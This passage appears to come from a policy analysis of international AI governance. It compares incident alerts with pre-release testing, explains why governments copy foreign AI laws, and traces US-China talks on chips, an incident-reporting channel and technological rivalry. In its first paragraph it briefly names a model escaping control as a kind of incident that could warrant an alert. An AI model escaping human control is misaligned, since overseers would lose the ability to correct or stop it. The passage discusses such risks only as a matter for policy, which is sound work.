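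Alerts and tests could eventually support each other. Officials would have to agree on what counts as a model escaping control or a serious cyberattack to decide which incidents warrant an alert, and they would need much the same definitions for a common test. But an alert comes after something has gone wrong, so it can limit the damage from a dangerous model but does not keep the model off the market.

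### Market pressure, fear and rivalry

Market pressure has probably had the most effect on whether countries copy foreign laws. Companies that already follow European rules have less reason to resist similar ones at home, and governments find it easier to adapt an existing law than to write a new one. Imitation and domestic politics also played a part. The copied laws require little testing before release. The national institutes work together less because of market pressure than because few governments have enough people who can test a frontier model.

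There is little sign that access to the market for AI models has influenced the talks between the United States and China. Neither government has offered access to its customers in return for tests, or threatened to withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in China, so Beijing would have little to threaten them with. Regular tariff negotiations did help, by giving officials a place to discuss AI. Chips were the obvious thing to bargain with. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, but the United States tightened them in November and announced no Chinese concession on testing in return.

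Fear of accidents explains the timing better. The leaders discussed a dialogue in May but settled nothing. They agreed to one in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents that summer, and the most concrete result was a channel for reporting incidents. The order of events does not prove the cause, since a scheduled state visit also gives officials a reason to announce something. Still, a government that mainly wanted to protect its companies' sales would have had little use for such a channel.

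Each government fears the other's lead, so it wants to know what the other's models can do but is unwilling to show its own. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials object to safety measures that could stop their companies from catching up. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that both sides might prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.
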